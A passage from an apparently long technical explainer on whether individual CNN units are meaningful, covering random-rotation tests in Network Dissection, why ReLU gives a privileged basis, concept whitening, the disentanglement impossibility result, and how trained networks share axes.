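- **Hypothesis 1:** Concepts appear along most directions, so a unit matches a concept for the same reason that any other direction would.
- **Hypothesis 2:** Directions that match concepts are unusual, and training places concepts on the unit axes.

Under Hypothesis 1, replacing the unit axes with random ones should change which concepts the axes match but leave the number of matched concepts about the same. Under Hypothesis 2, that number should drop.

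### Why a rotation changes no prediction

A rotation multiplies the activation vector at every image position by an orthogonal matrix Q, whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Q also has determinant 1, which rules out reflections. With two units, a 45° rotation turns the activations (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). Each new value mixes both old ones, but the lengths of the activation vectors and the angles between them stay the same. Multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ reverses the rotation, because QᵀQ is the identity matrix.

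Let f(x) be the layer's output for image x, and let g be the rest of the network, so that the prediction is g(f(x)). The rotated layer outputs r = Qf(x). Now replace g with g'(r) = g(Qᵀr), which reverses the rotation before continuing as before:

g'(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The two networks give the same output for every image. If g begins with a weighted sum that has weights W, replacing W with WQᵀ reverses the rotation without an extra step.

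The same holds for a linear classifier trained on the layer. If x is now the activation vector and w the weights for one class, then

w·x = wᵀQᵀQx = (Qw)·(Qx)

so the weights Qw give the same result on the rotated layer as w gives on the original. Researchers often add a penalty on the squared length of w to discourage large weights. Qw has the same length as w, so the penalty is also the same. Every classifier for one layer therefore has an equally good counterpart for the other, and the best classifiers for the two layers are equally accurate.

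This guarantee does not cover methods that treat each unit separately, such as random forests, which scored lower than neural networks on the mixed robot-arm values in *DCI-ES*. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights can also change under rotation.

### An example with 32 perfect detectors

Suppose a layer has 32 units and the images contain 32 non-overlapping concepts, each covering 0.5% of the pixels. Each unit has an activation of 1 on its own concept and 0 elsewhere. The 0.5% of pixels where a unit is most active are exactly its concept, so its IoU is 1, and the layer has 32 unique detectors.

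A Hadamard matrix can mix these units evenly. It contains only +1 and −1, and any two of its rows, or any two of its columns, agree in exactly half of their positions. The version for four units has these signs:

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New unit 1 | + | + | + | + |
| New unit 2 | + | − | + | − |
| New unit 3 | + | + | − | − |
| New unit 4 | + | − | − | + |

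The standard 32-by-32 version has one row of 32 plus signs and 31 rows with 16 plus signs and 16 minus signs. Dividing it by √32 gives every row a length of 1 and makes it a rotation. The scores of the new units then follow in five steps:

1. On a pixel of concept c, only old unit c is active, so the new activations are the entries in column c of the matrix. Each is +1/√32 or −1/√32, about 0.177 in size. On the 84% of pixels without a concept, every new unit is at 0.
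2. A new unit with 16 plus signs reaches its highest value on 16 concepts, which together cover 16 × 0.5% = 8% of the pixels.
3. Only 0.5% of the pixels can count as active, which is one sixteenth of the tied pixels. If ties break evenly, the unit is active on one sixteenth of each of the 16 concepts, or 0.03125% of all pixels per concept.
4. The union of the active area and any one of these concepts is 0.5% + 0.5% − 0.03125% = 0.96875% of the pixels. The IoU is 0.03125/0.96875 = 1/31, or about 0.032.
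5. The new unit with 32 plus signs spreads its active area over all the concepts, so its best IoU is only 1/63, or about 0.016.

The best score falls from 1 to 0.032, below the cut-off of 0.04, and the number of detectors falls from 32 to 0.

After the rotation, a linear classifier makes the same predictions and still separates the concepts perfectly, although no single unit does. In the original layer, the classifier for concept c needs a weight of 1 on unit c and 0 on the others. In the rotated layer, its weights are the entries in column c of the rotation matrix. On a pixel of concept c, the classifier adds 32 products of 1/32 each, which makes 1. On a pixel of any other concept, 16 products are 1/32 and 16 are −1/32, which makes 0.

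This result depends on how ties are handled. Network Dissection counts every pixel at or above the threshold as active, so it would keep all the tied pixels. The active area would then be 8% of the pixels and the IoU would be 0.5/8 = 0.0625, which passes. With 64 units and 64 such concepts, the best IoU would be 1/32, which fails even with all ties kept. In a real network, a unit's highest activations rarely tie exactly.

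Real units also differ in how strongly they respond, so some detectors can remain after rotation. Suppose one concept has 16 plus signs in its column and produces an activation of 3 instead of 1. The 16 new units with those plus signs then respond to it three times as strongly as to anything else. Their active pixels coincide with the concept, so each has an IoU of 1. The rotated layer has 16 detectors but only one unique detector, because they all match the same concept.

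### Rotating conv5 in AlexNet

Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205, a dataset with 205 scene categories. To draw the rotation matrix Q, they filled a 256-by-256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and applied the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which takes each column in turn, removes the part that lies along earlier columns, and rescales the rest to length 1. This makes every rotation in SO(256), the set of all rotations in 256 dimensions, equally likely. A typical weight in such a matrix is about 1/16 in size, so each new unit blends nearly all the old ones.

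The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. This contradicts Hypothesis 1 and fits Hypothesis 2.

Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, written Q^α, where α ranges from 0 (the original layer) to 1 (the full rotation). A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of separate turns in 128 planes, each by its own angle. The Schur decomposition finds these planes, and Q^α turns each by a fraction α of its angle. The number of unique detectors decreased as α grew.

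The amount of mixing is not proportional to α. For a random Q, the average weight of a new unit on the old unit in the same position is about sin(πα)/(πα), which is 0.94 at α = 0.2, 0.64 at α = 0.5 and 0.23 at α = 0.8. Halfway through the rotation, that old unit still has by far the largest weight in the new one, but the other 255 old units together make up about 60% of the new unit's squared length.

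Some detectors remain after a full rotation, so some random directions match concepts. One possible reason is that the strengths are unequal, as in the example. Another is that each new unit can match any of 1,197 concepts, and the cut-off is lenient for small concepts.

In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on the 365 scene categories of Places365 and one on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors dropped in both, but more in the Places365 network. They attribute the larger drop to that network starting with more of them.

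They also compared the best single unit for each of five concepts with the best direction in a rotated layer. For most concepts, the unit matched the concept better, judging by both IoU and its top images. But for heads, the rotated direction's top images looked highly consistent, although its IoU over the whole dataset was lower.

Rotation preserves distances, so images with similar activation vectors stay close together. If one image scores very high along a random direction, its near neighbours usually do too, so the top images look coherent whatever the direction. This probably explains why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between single units and random directions. IoU also counts the rest of the active area and the parts of the concept that the direction misses.

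The proof shows that later layers exist that would work equally well with the rotated layer, but not that training will find them. Zhou and colleagues tested this on an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on Places365. They froze the network up to pool5, the pooled output of conv5, and retrained the three layers above it from random weights. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with a random rotation of pool5. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is small compared with the gain from retraining, so the rotation barely hindered learning.

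### Whether ordinary training produces rotated layers

Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is neither an inevitable result of discriminative power nor a prerequisite for it. The rotated layer is enough to establish this, because it is as accurate as the original but much less interpretable. But the researchers applied the rotation themselves, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would ever produce such a layer, or that equally accurate networks usually differ this much.

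One way to test whether training leaves a network's axes arbitrary is to train two networks separately and compare their units. If the axes were arbitrary, the units would match no better than chance. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) paired similar units across networks and measured how strongly their responses correlated. Their score ignores the order of the units, but unlike most measures of similarity between networks, it changes when one network is rotated. They found that individual units in deep layers match across networks better than chance.

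Training does not lead to one unique set of axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) compares pairs of ResNet-20 networks trained from different random starting weights, with their units paired up as well as possible. The correlation between paired units stayed well below 1 and barely changed in networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, the correlation was lower for two trained networks than for two untrained ones.

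These results are compatible, since units can match better than chance without being the same. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) similarly reports that, in nearly every comparison of a language model with another model or with human brain responses, the model's own axes aligned better than randomly rotated ones but worse than the best possible axes. For CNNs, the evidence suggests that training favours some axes over others but still allows many good sets of axes. Layers as thoroughly mixed as the one Bau and colleagues constructed are probably not typical.

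### Whether the unit basis is the best one

The unit basis did much better than random rotations, but this is only weak evidence that it is the most interpretable basis. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 256 × 255/2 = 32,640 adjustable angles, so ten random rotations show how a typical one scores but are very unlikely to include an exceptionally good one.

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, searched for a better rotation directly. They reasoned that if each axis detects one concept, any position in an image should activate only a few axes, because it cannot be a car, a plane and the sky at the same time. Their method starts from the unit basis and adjusts the axes, without using concept labels, until:

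- each position activates few axes,
- at least one of them responds strongly, and
- every axis responds to a reasonable share of the positions.

The third requirement was essential. Without it, the total score of the new axes fell well below that of the units.

To compare the two bases, Doumanoglou and colleagues labelled the axes with Broden and scored them on images not used in the search. They counted detectors at every IoU cut-off from 0 to 1 and took the area under the curve, so the score doesn't depend on the 0.04 cut-off. This area equals the sum of the IoUs of all axes when every detector is counted, or the sum of the best IoU for each concept used as a label when only unique detectors are counted. The new axes scored higher than the units on both measures in a ResNet-18, an AlexNet and a GoogLeNet. In a VGG-16, they scored higher on the first measure and about the same on the second.

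These results suggest that the unit basis is not the best one, but the comparison is flawed because the new axes used activation thresholds that the method had learned, while the units used the fixed 0.5% rule. The fixed rule limits how high the IoU can be for large concepts, so some of the improvement may come from the learned thresholds rather than the new axes. Scoring both bases with the same rule would separate the two effects.

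### Rotating a layer towards chosen concepts

If a rotation can remove the match between units and concepts, another can create it. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, built a module that does this during training. It replaces a batch normalisation layer, a common component that rescales each unit to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Concept whitening has two parts:

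1. **Whitening.** The module subtracts the mean from the activation vectors and multiplies them by a matrix W that satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is their covariance matrix. The resulting axes are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1.
2. **Rotation.** Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so QᵀW works as well as W for every orthogonal Q. The module uses this freedom to choose the Q that gives each selected concept the highest average activation on its own axis.

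Most training steps improve classification with Q fixed, but after every 20 batches of images, one step turns Q towards the concepts while keeping it orthogonal. The concept examples can come from a separate dataset. Chen and colleagues cropped images of 80 kinds of object from MS COCO, a collection of photographs with marked objects.

They inserted the module into networks already trained on Places365 and trained them for one more epoch (one pass through the training images). The table gives accuracies averaged over five runs, each with three randomly chosen concepts, and over different positions of the module.

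| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, and two networks improved slightly. Raising the number of concepts from three to nine in ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by less than 0.5 points. The module's position also made little difference. ResNet-18 reached 53.9% or 54.0% with the module anywhere from layer 2 to layer 12, and 53.5% with it in layer 16.

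Rotation may reduce accuracy somewhat more than measured, because the original networks apparently did not get the extra epoch of training. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, retraining the top layers of AlexNet without rotation raised accuracy by 1.6 points. A fairer comparison would give the original networks the same additional training.

The proof of equal predictions does not apply here, because whitening changes distances and so is not a rotation. The module also sits before the activation function, where Brown and colleagues found that later layers could not undo a random rotation even after retraining. The small loss of accuracy is therefore an experimental finding about these networks and may not hold for others.

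Chen and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well an axis matched its concept. The AUC is the probability that a random image of the concept activates the axis more than a random image of another object. A perfect axis scores 1, and an uninformative one scores 0.5.

| Concept | Module in layer 2 | Module in layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Bed | 0.69 | 0.91 |
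| Person | 0.76 | 0.97 |

In layer 2, the top images on the airplane axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. Assigning an axis to a concept does not enable an early layer to recognise that concept. Across 14 concepts, the axes were generally purer than both the best single units of standard networks and the directions from linear classifiers trained to detect the concepts.

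Chen and colleagues also trained a network without whitening but with an additional objective, to classify the concepts from its first few units. They then compared the similarity between activation vectors of different concepts with the similarity between vectors of the same concept. The average ratio of the first to the second was 0.94 in a standard network, 0.85 with the additional objective and 0.35 with concept whitening. Even after units were trained to tell concepts apart, the vectors of different concepts still pointed in much the same direction.

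The experiments assigned concepts to at most nine of the 512 axes in layer 16 of ResNet-18 at once, so these results do not show that concept whitening makes a whole layer interpretable. AUC compares whole images, so unlike IoU, it does not test whether an axis responds in the right place. Chen and colleagues add that forcing all axes to be uncorrelated may be too strict, since concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" tend to occur together. They suggest allowing correlations within groups of related axes.

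### Why unlabelled data cannot determine the axes

A similar ambiguity affects networks that learn without labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation for arbitrary data from unlabelled examples alone.

Suppose that two or more independent factors z, such as the size and brightness of a lamp, determine what an image looks like. The theorem states that infinitely many reversible transformations of z produce new factors with exactly the same distribution, even though each new factor depends on all the old ones. The proof constructs them as follows:

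1. Replace the value of each factor with its percentile, so that every factor is evenly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. Together, the factors now form a round cloud of points that looks the same from every direction.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. The cloud keeps its distribution, but each coordinate now mixes all the factors. For 32 factors, the Hadamard matrix divided by √32 would do.
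4. Reverse the second and first steps to return to the original scales.

Two image generators, one using the old factors and one using the new, can produce the same images with the same frequencies. A method that uses only the images cannot determine which generator made them. If its representation separates one set of factors, it mixes the other.

The theorem applies to data in general, and real data may have structure that helps. Locatello and colleagues therefore conclude that success depends on the assumptions built into the method and on whether those assumptions suit the data, not that the task is impossible in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the true factors rather than a mixture of them.

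To test existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six VAE variants with seven image sets, six strengths of the term meant to encourage disentanglement, and 50 random starts. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. None of the criteria that work without labels reliably identified the good models. Even when judged by the same score, settings that had scored well on one image set did at least as well as randomly chosen settings on another only 59.3% of the time.

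The theorem does not apply directly to the Places networks, because they were trained with scene labels. But the rotation proof shows that scene labels do not determine the axes either, since a rotated layer can produce the same predictions. The unit axes still matched far more concepts than random axes did, although training used no object labels. Something other than prediction accuracy must therefore favour the unit axes, and an obvious candidate is the activation function, which acts on each unit separately.

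## Why the activation function matters to single units

If the activation function favours the unit axes, those axes form a privileged basis, one that the architecture or training procedure distinguishes from all others. Without a privileged basis, there is no particular reason to score units instead of random directions, so it makes sense to look for one before running Network Dissection. The first part of this check requires only knowing which operations come before and after the layer.

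### Two units with and without ReLU

In a network without activation functions, each layer's weights can undo any rotation of the previous layer's outputs. Brown and colleagues point out that a single unit could then respond to any mixture of concepts without affecting the network's output.

Suppose one layer of such a network has two units with values (a, b), and the next layer computes 3a + b. A 45° rotation replaces the values with u = (a − b)/√2 and v = (a + b)/√2. The next layer can compensate by computing √2u + 2√2v, which equals 3a + b for every a and b.

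With a ReLU between the two layers, rotating before the ReLU instead of after it can change the result. The table shows two inputs, which give the units the values (1, 3) and (2, 2). Each cell shows what reaches the next layer and the resulting output.

| | First input: (1, 3) | Second input: (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | (1, 3), output 6 | (2, 2), output 8 |
| ReLU, then rotation | (−1.41, 2.83), output 6 | (0, 2.83), output 8 |
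| Rotation, then ReLU | (0, 2.83), output 8 | (0, 2.83), output 8 |

In the last row, the rotation turns the first input into (−1.41, 2.83), and ReLU sets the negative value to zero. The next layer then receives the same values for both inputs, so no choice of weights can give 6 for one and 8 for the other, even with more layers.

ReLU also discards information in the original network whenever a or b is negative, but training adjusted the weights with those losses in place. After the rotation, ReLU discards different information, and the weights were not trained for that loss.

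### Which transformations pass through ReLU

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly how much freedom an activation function leaves. They look for invertible matrices A that have an invertible partner B such that, for every vector z of values before the activation function,

ReLU(Az) = B · ReLU(z)

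For some matrices A, applying A before ReLU has the same effect as applying a partner matrix B after it, and the next layer can undo B. These are the matrices that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number, and for them B equals A.

The case of two units is short enough to prove here. Let A have the rows (p, q) and (r, s).

1. Take z = (−1, 0). ReLU(z) is (0, 0), so the right side is zero. The left side is ReLU(−p, −r), which is zero only if neither p nor r is negative. Taking z = (0, −1) gives the same result for q and s.
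2. Take z = (1, 0). Since p and r are not negative, ReLU changes nothing on either side, and the first column of B must be (p, r). The second column follows in the same way from z = (0, 1), so B = A.
3. Take z = (1, −t) for some positive t. ReLU(z) is (1, 0), so the right side is (p, r). The first entry on the left is ReLU(p − tq), which equals p only if p or q is zero. In the same way, r or s must be zero.
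4. Each row therefore has at most one nonzero entry. Because A is invertible, each row has exactly one, and the two are in different columns.

The remaining matrices either scale the two units, turning (a, b) into (pa, sb), or scale and swap them, giving (qb, ra), where p, q, r and s are positive. A 45° rotation fails because it has four nonzero entries, one of them negative. The only rotation of two units that passes is the rotation by 0°.

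Godfrey and colleagues also state the result geometrically. Each unit has a ray, a half-line from zero that contains the vectors in which only that unit is active. The matrices that pass through ReLU are exactly the ones that map this set of rays onto itself. If all these matrices map a finite set of rays onto itself, every ray in that set must lie along a unit axis, in the positive or negative direction. For example, the ray through (1, 1) cannot belong to such a set, because repeatedly doubling the second unit moves it to (1, 2), then to (1, 4), and so on without end. The same doubling leaves the ray through (1, 0) in place. The activation function alone therefore determines the unit axes.

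Most other common activation functions give similar results. The sigmoid, which squeezes values into the range from 0 to 1, allows only reordering. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them, allows the same matrices as ReLU. With no activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies.

Transformations that pass through ReLU do not affect a Network Dissection score. Reordering the units leaves the same units in the layer, and multiplying a unit by a positive number multiplies its activation threshold by the same number, so the active area stays the same. The number of unique detectors can change only under transformations that do not pass through ReLU. This property suits a measure of single units in a ReLU network.

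### Rotations before and after the activation function

Godfrey and colleagues tested whether retraining can compensate for a rotation that no later layer can undo exactly. They used a five-layer CNN with about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They transformed one layer's output before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when the transformation randomly reordered the units and multiplied each by a random positive number than when it was a random rotation.

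Brown and colleagues ran a harsher version on a similar CNN with 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer before its activation function, froze it and retrained everything after it. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network. Accuracy fell sharply, about as far as in a network whose first layers kept their random starting weights. Rotating a single layer also clearly reduced accuracy, and the drop was larger for deeper layers.

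In the AlexNet test by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, a random rotation of pool5 lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points after retraining. The results are consistent because pool5 comes after ReLU and feeds into a weighted sum, whose weights can be retrained to undo the rotation, so the later layers don't depend on the unit axes. Those axes are special because the ReLU before pool5 had already acted on each unit separately before the rotation.

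One can check a layer by listing the steps on either side of it that treat each unit separately. The usual one is ReLU. Max pooling is another, because it keeps each unit's largest value in each small neighbourhood, so a rotation between ReLU and max pooling also couldn't be undone exactly after the pooling. If no step treats the units separately, the architecture gives no reason to prefer their axes to other directions, and only an experiment can show whether training has made those axes special.

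### Removing a ReLU from ResNet-50

This does not prove that human concepts follow the axes that ReLU singles out. Godfrey and colleagues tested whether they do by applying Network Dissection to networks with and without an activation function on the layer under study.

Each residual block in ResNet-50 passes its input through a few convolutional layers, adds the result back to the input, and applies a ReLU to the sum. Godfrey and colleagues removed that last ReLU, trained the modified network on ImageNet to 76.1% accuracy, and scored the block output under the same gradual rotations that Bau and colleagues had used on AlexNet. They ran the same test on a standard ResNet-50 and on ConvNeXt, whose blocks also lack an activation function after the sum.

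| Network | ReLU after the sum | Share of interpretable units as the rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Yes | Falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | No | Stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | Rises |

The results fit the idea that the activation function makes concepts line up with units. They also mean the drop in AlexNet was not a general property of trained CNNs. For the block outputs of the two networks without the last ReLU, the label "lamp detector" would be no more informative about a unit than about a random direction.

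Differences in training do not affect the trend within a network, because each network is compared only with itself, but they do affect comparisons between networks. Both networks without the last ReLU had far fewer units that matched concepts than the standard ResNet-50. If the two ResNets were equally accurate, they would be an example of ordinarily trained networks with the same discriminative power but different interpretability, which the artificial rotation could not provide. But Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified network themselves for 88 epochs and used pretrained weights for the standard one. A convincing pair would need the same training recipe and closely matched accuracy.

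For a convolutional layer inside the residual blocks, the share of interpretable units tended to rise with rotation, even in the standard ResNet-50, which has ReLUs inside its blocks. This result fits the theory poorly, and Godfrey and colleagues call it surprising. Their theory is also weaker for layers inside a block. At the end of a block, a transformation can still pass through if every block connected by the shortcut uses the same transformation, but they found no equivalent rule for layers inside a block.

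The measure may explain some of the rise, because the share counts every detector, even when several match the same concept. As in the earlier example with 32 units, an even mixture can turn one strong unit into 16 detectors of the same concept. If the other 31 units respond only faintly and match nothing, the share rises from 3% to 50%, although the layer still matches only one concept. Rotation would raise the share in this way if a few strong units dominate the layers inside the blocks. A count of unique detectors in those layers would show whether this happened.

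### An activation function that acts on other axes

In all of these networks, the activation function acts along the unit axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, built activation functions that act along other directions. In one network, the layer under study had 24 units, and the activation function applied tanh (which squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1) along 48 directions, most of which did not line up with the unit axes. If the activation function is what makes activations cluster around the unit axes in other networks, activations in this network should cluster around those 48 directions instead. If they cluster around the unit axes for another reason, they should still do so here.

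The method tests this as follows:

1. Choose two of the axes. Together they define a plane through zero.
2. Turn a pointer through a full circle in that plane.
3. At each angle, count the share of activation vectors that lie within a cone around the pointer. In the main experiments, the cone reached about 26° to each side.
4. Repeat for the other pairs of axes. If the activations cluster around the axes, the share peaks each time the pointer passes one.

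Bird applied it to small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR photographs. Before training, the share was very low at every angle. After training, it rose and fell with the angle in a pattern that matched the activation function's own directions. The share showed no such pattern around the unit axes or around random axes.

Several precautions make the activation function the likely cause. Bird trained the networks using plain gradient descent with momentum, without normalisation or regularisation, so that no other part of the training favoured particular axes. There was also no activation function immediately before the measured layer, so the clusters had to come from the learned weights. But the effect was uneven. In some planes, a peak contained around 90% of the images, while many others contained almost none. The networks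 were also small and had no convolutions, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in a large CNN with several influences on its axes at once.

### Special axes without an activation function

Other evidence suggests that the activation function is not the only cause. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) used network units to predict one person's fMRI responses to photographs, then refitted the prediction using only the units with the largest weights. If a few units predict nearly as well as the whole layer, the relevant information is concentrated in them. They compared this concentration with that of randomly rotated copies of the layer.

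Some vision transformers showed strong concentration in layers whose outputs have no activation function. In a few, the units did as well as principal components, the axes that capture the most variance in the activations. Among transformers with the same architecture, those that learned from image captions or unlabelled images had more specialised units than those trained to classify ImageNet.

The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training, is a leading candidate for the cause. Adam, a common optimiser, scales each weight's update separately. Since each weight belongs to particular units, Adam's updates depend on the unit axes in a way that plain gradient descent's do not.

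Language models provide a larger test. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and no activation function acts on that vector directly. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* compares the residual streams of 12 models by pairing each unit of one model with the most similar unit of another. The average correlation between pairs was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original axes gave the higher correlation in every comparison. The study also followed models of five sizes through training. The advantage of the original axes was about 0.003 at the start, too small to distinguish from zero, and about 0.014 at the end, so most of it came from learning. One possible source is the Adam optimizer. Another is that each unit of the residual stream comes to respond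 to the same kinds of input as a few units inside the blocks, where activation functions do act.

These findings do not directly contradict the ResNet-50 result, because Robinson and Bonner measured how few units it takes to predict brain responses, whereas Godfrey and colleagues counted units that match concepts in Broden. A layer's axes could be special by the first measure and still match the listed concepts no better than random directions do. For a layer without an activation function, running the rotation control is safer than assuming either answer.

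### Whether different networks share their axes

A privileged basis limits the choice of axes but does not determine what each axis responds to. Brown and colleagues found that separately trained networks do not settle on the same units, however wide they are. Some earlier evidence had suggested that wide networks do, because researchers could reorder the units of one to match another, average the two sets of weights, and lose less than two percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. But Brown and colleagues show that averaging does less harm as width increases even without reordering, and also when one of the two networks is random. The small loss in accuracy is therefore probably due to wide networks tolerating noise better, not to their units matching.

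Godfrey and colleagues measured the mismatch by stitching, which feeds the output of one network's early layers into another network's later layers through a small connecting layer. They used pairs of CNNs with 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals when the connecting layer could form any weighted sums of the units. When it could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points at all but one layer. Much of the difference between two networks is therefore in the order and scale of their units, but some of it is in what the units respond to.

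The early layers seem to strongly influence the axes of later layers. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one trained network into another and froze them, the units in the remaining layers matched much better, in both ConvNeXt and vision transformers.

However, the axes of different systems clearly match better than random rotations do. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025, published in full in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues found consistent axes across people's brains and across networks with different architectures and training objectives. In both vision and hearing, axes also matched between brain regions and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that the original axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring than rotated ones. According to *Partially canonical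 axes*, the axes of CNNs and of the perceptual parts of the brain come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models do.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a mathematical reason for such agreement. Suppose two ReLU networks are equivalent up to weighted sums and offsets at two neighbouring layers. ReLU bends each unit's response at zero, and no weighted sum can remove a bend, so the bends in the two networks must be in the same places. The units therefore match one to one, up to order and scale. This applies only to units that the task uses, meaning those whose values cross zero on the data and which the next layer gives some weight. If the task requires at least m such units and the first network's layer has d units, the share of matched units is at least m/d.

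The guarantee weakens as networks get larger. If a task requires 200 units, at least 78% of the units must match in a layer of 256, but only 2.4% in a layer of 8,192. Yamins and Nayebi therefore state their main conclusions for networks close to the minimum size needed to solve a hard task. The wide networks that Brown and colleagues studied are much larger than that, so their mismatched units do not contradict the theorem. The theorem also assumes exact equivalence, though Yamins and Nayebi provide approximate versions.

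Another possible reason for shared axes is that some axes work better than others. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 CNNs on CIFAR-10 with an extra objective to either match or avoid the axes of a reference network. The networks that matched were more accurate whichever layer the objective applied to, and the gap was larger for deeper layers. But matching a trained network also passes on some of what that network has learned, while avoiding it may force a network to give up useful features. The similarity score in the objective reflects the content of the whole layer as well as its axes. A better control would train networks to match a rotated copy of the reference, which has the same content along different axes.

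### Special to the network or meaningful to people

*Partially canonical axes* distinguishes the claim that an axis recurs across separately trained systems from the claim that it corresponds to something people can interpret. Researchers can test the first without any list of concepts, but testing the second requires a set of labels to compare the axis with. An axis can pass one test and fail the other. A unit that responds to several unrelated things can still be special if it carries more information about some of them than a random direction would.

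The theorem about ReLU concerns neither claim. It doesn't refer to data, so it applies equally to an untrained network with random weights. The units of that network are privileged, but they haven't been trained to detect lamps. In the trained Places network, many units did not detect objects, even though all the units in a layer have the same activation function. The activation function can explain why the concepts a network learns tend to end up on unit axes, but not which concepts it learns or whether people have a word for them.

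In Bird's autoencoders, activations across the whole image set clustered clearly around the activation function's axes, but it was less clear what the axes meant. To find out, Bird selected a few and compared their responses across classes of photographs. One separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs, horses and deer, which might mean that it detects sky or water. Another separated vehicles from cats and dogs. Bird describes these interpretations as subjective, and some other axes did not vary by class in this way.

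Language models have both properties to some degree. In *Partially canonical axes*, the original axes correlated better than rotated ones with all five kinds of linguistic feature. Their average advantage ranged from 0.018 for grammatical correctness to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people associate a word with senses such as sight or touch. Here too, the best rotation did far better than the original axes, so most of the structure matching these features does not lie along single units.

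*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) reduced each of 162 vision models to a small set of dimensions that explain which objects the model represents as similar. The dimensions that reappeared in many models were easier to interpret than those specific to one model, and differences in architecture, training data or performance did not account for which ones reappeared. But these dimensions come from similarities between objects, and similarities based on distances or angles stay the same under any rotation of a model's feature space. A dimension can therefore be common to many models and easy to interpret without matching any single unit in them.

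## Comparing trained networks on interpretability and accuracy

Bau and colleagues showed that equally accurate layers can differ greatly in how many concepts their units match, but they did so with the rotated layer, which they built for that purpose. To find out how much ordinarily trained networks differ, researchers have to compare networks that also vary in size, training data and content, so the result depends partly on how they set up the comparison.

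### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of networks must use the same concepts, images and thresholds for each one. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), which describes units by logical combinations of concepts, shows how much scores can depend on the source of the concept regions. For one range of activations, the average IoU was 0.077 with regions marked by people, 0.193 with a segmentation model that has a fixed list of labels, and between 0.189 and 0.276 with five open-vocabulary models. If two labs scored identical networks, one using the regions marked by people and the other using the highest-scoring open-vocabulary model, the second lab's network would look more than three times as interpretable as the first's.

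The label can also change with the number of images used, as in an example from Yan and colleagues where CLIP-Dissect labelled the same unit "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage".

The layers also have to be comparable. Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layer of each network, because most detectors for objects and other high-level concepts appear there. When they scored several layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, the higher layers of every network had more object and scene detectors. A difference between the middle of one network and the end of another could therefore come from depth rather than architecture.

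Even the last layers are not fully equivalent. At the usual input size, the activation maps have 14 by 14 positions in VGG-16, each covering about 0.5% of the image, but only 7 by 7 in ResNet-152, each covering about 2%. A ResNet-152 unit can therefore outline small objects only coarsely, which may lower its IoU for those objects.

The hardest thing to hold fixed is the number of units, which is 256 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 512 in VGG-16's and 2,048 in ResNet-152's. There are two common ways to summarise a layer:

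- **The count** is the number of unique detectors. It favours wide layers, which have more chances to match a concept.
- **The ratio** is the count divided by the number of units. It favours narrow layers, because a layer with more units than there are concepts cannot reach 100%. With Broden's 1,197 concepts, the limit for ResNet-152 is 58%.

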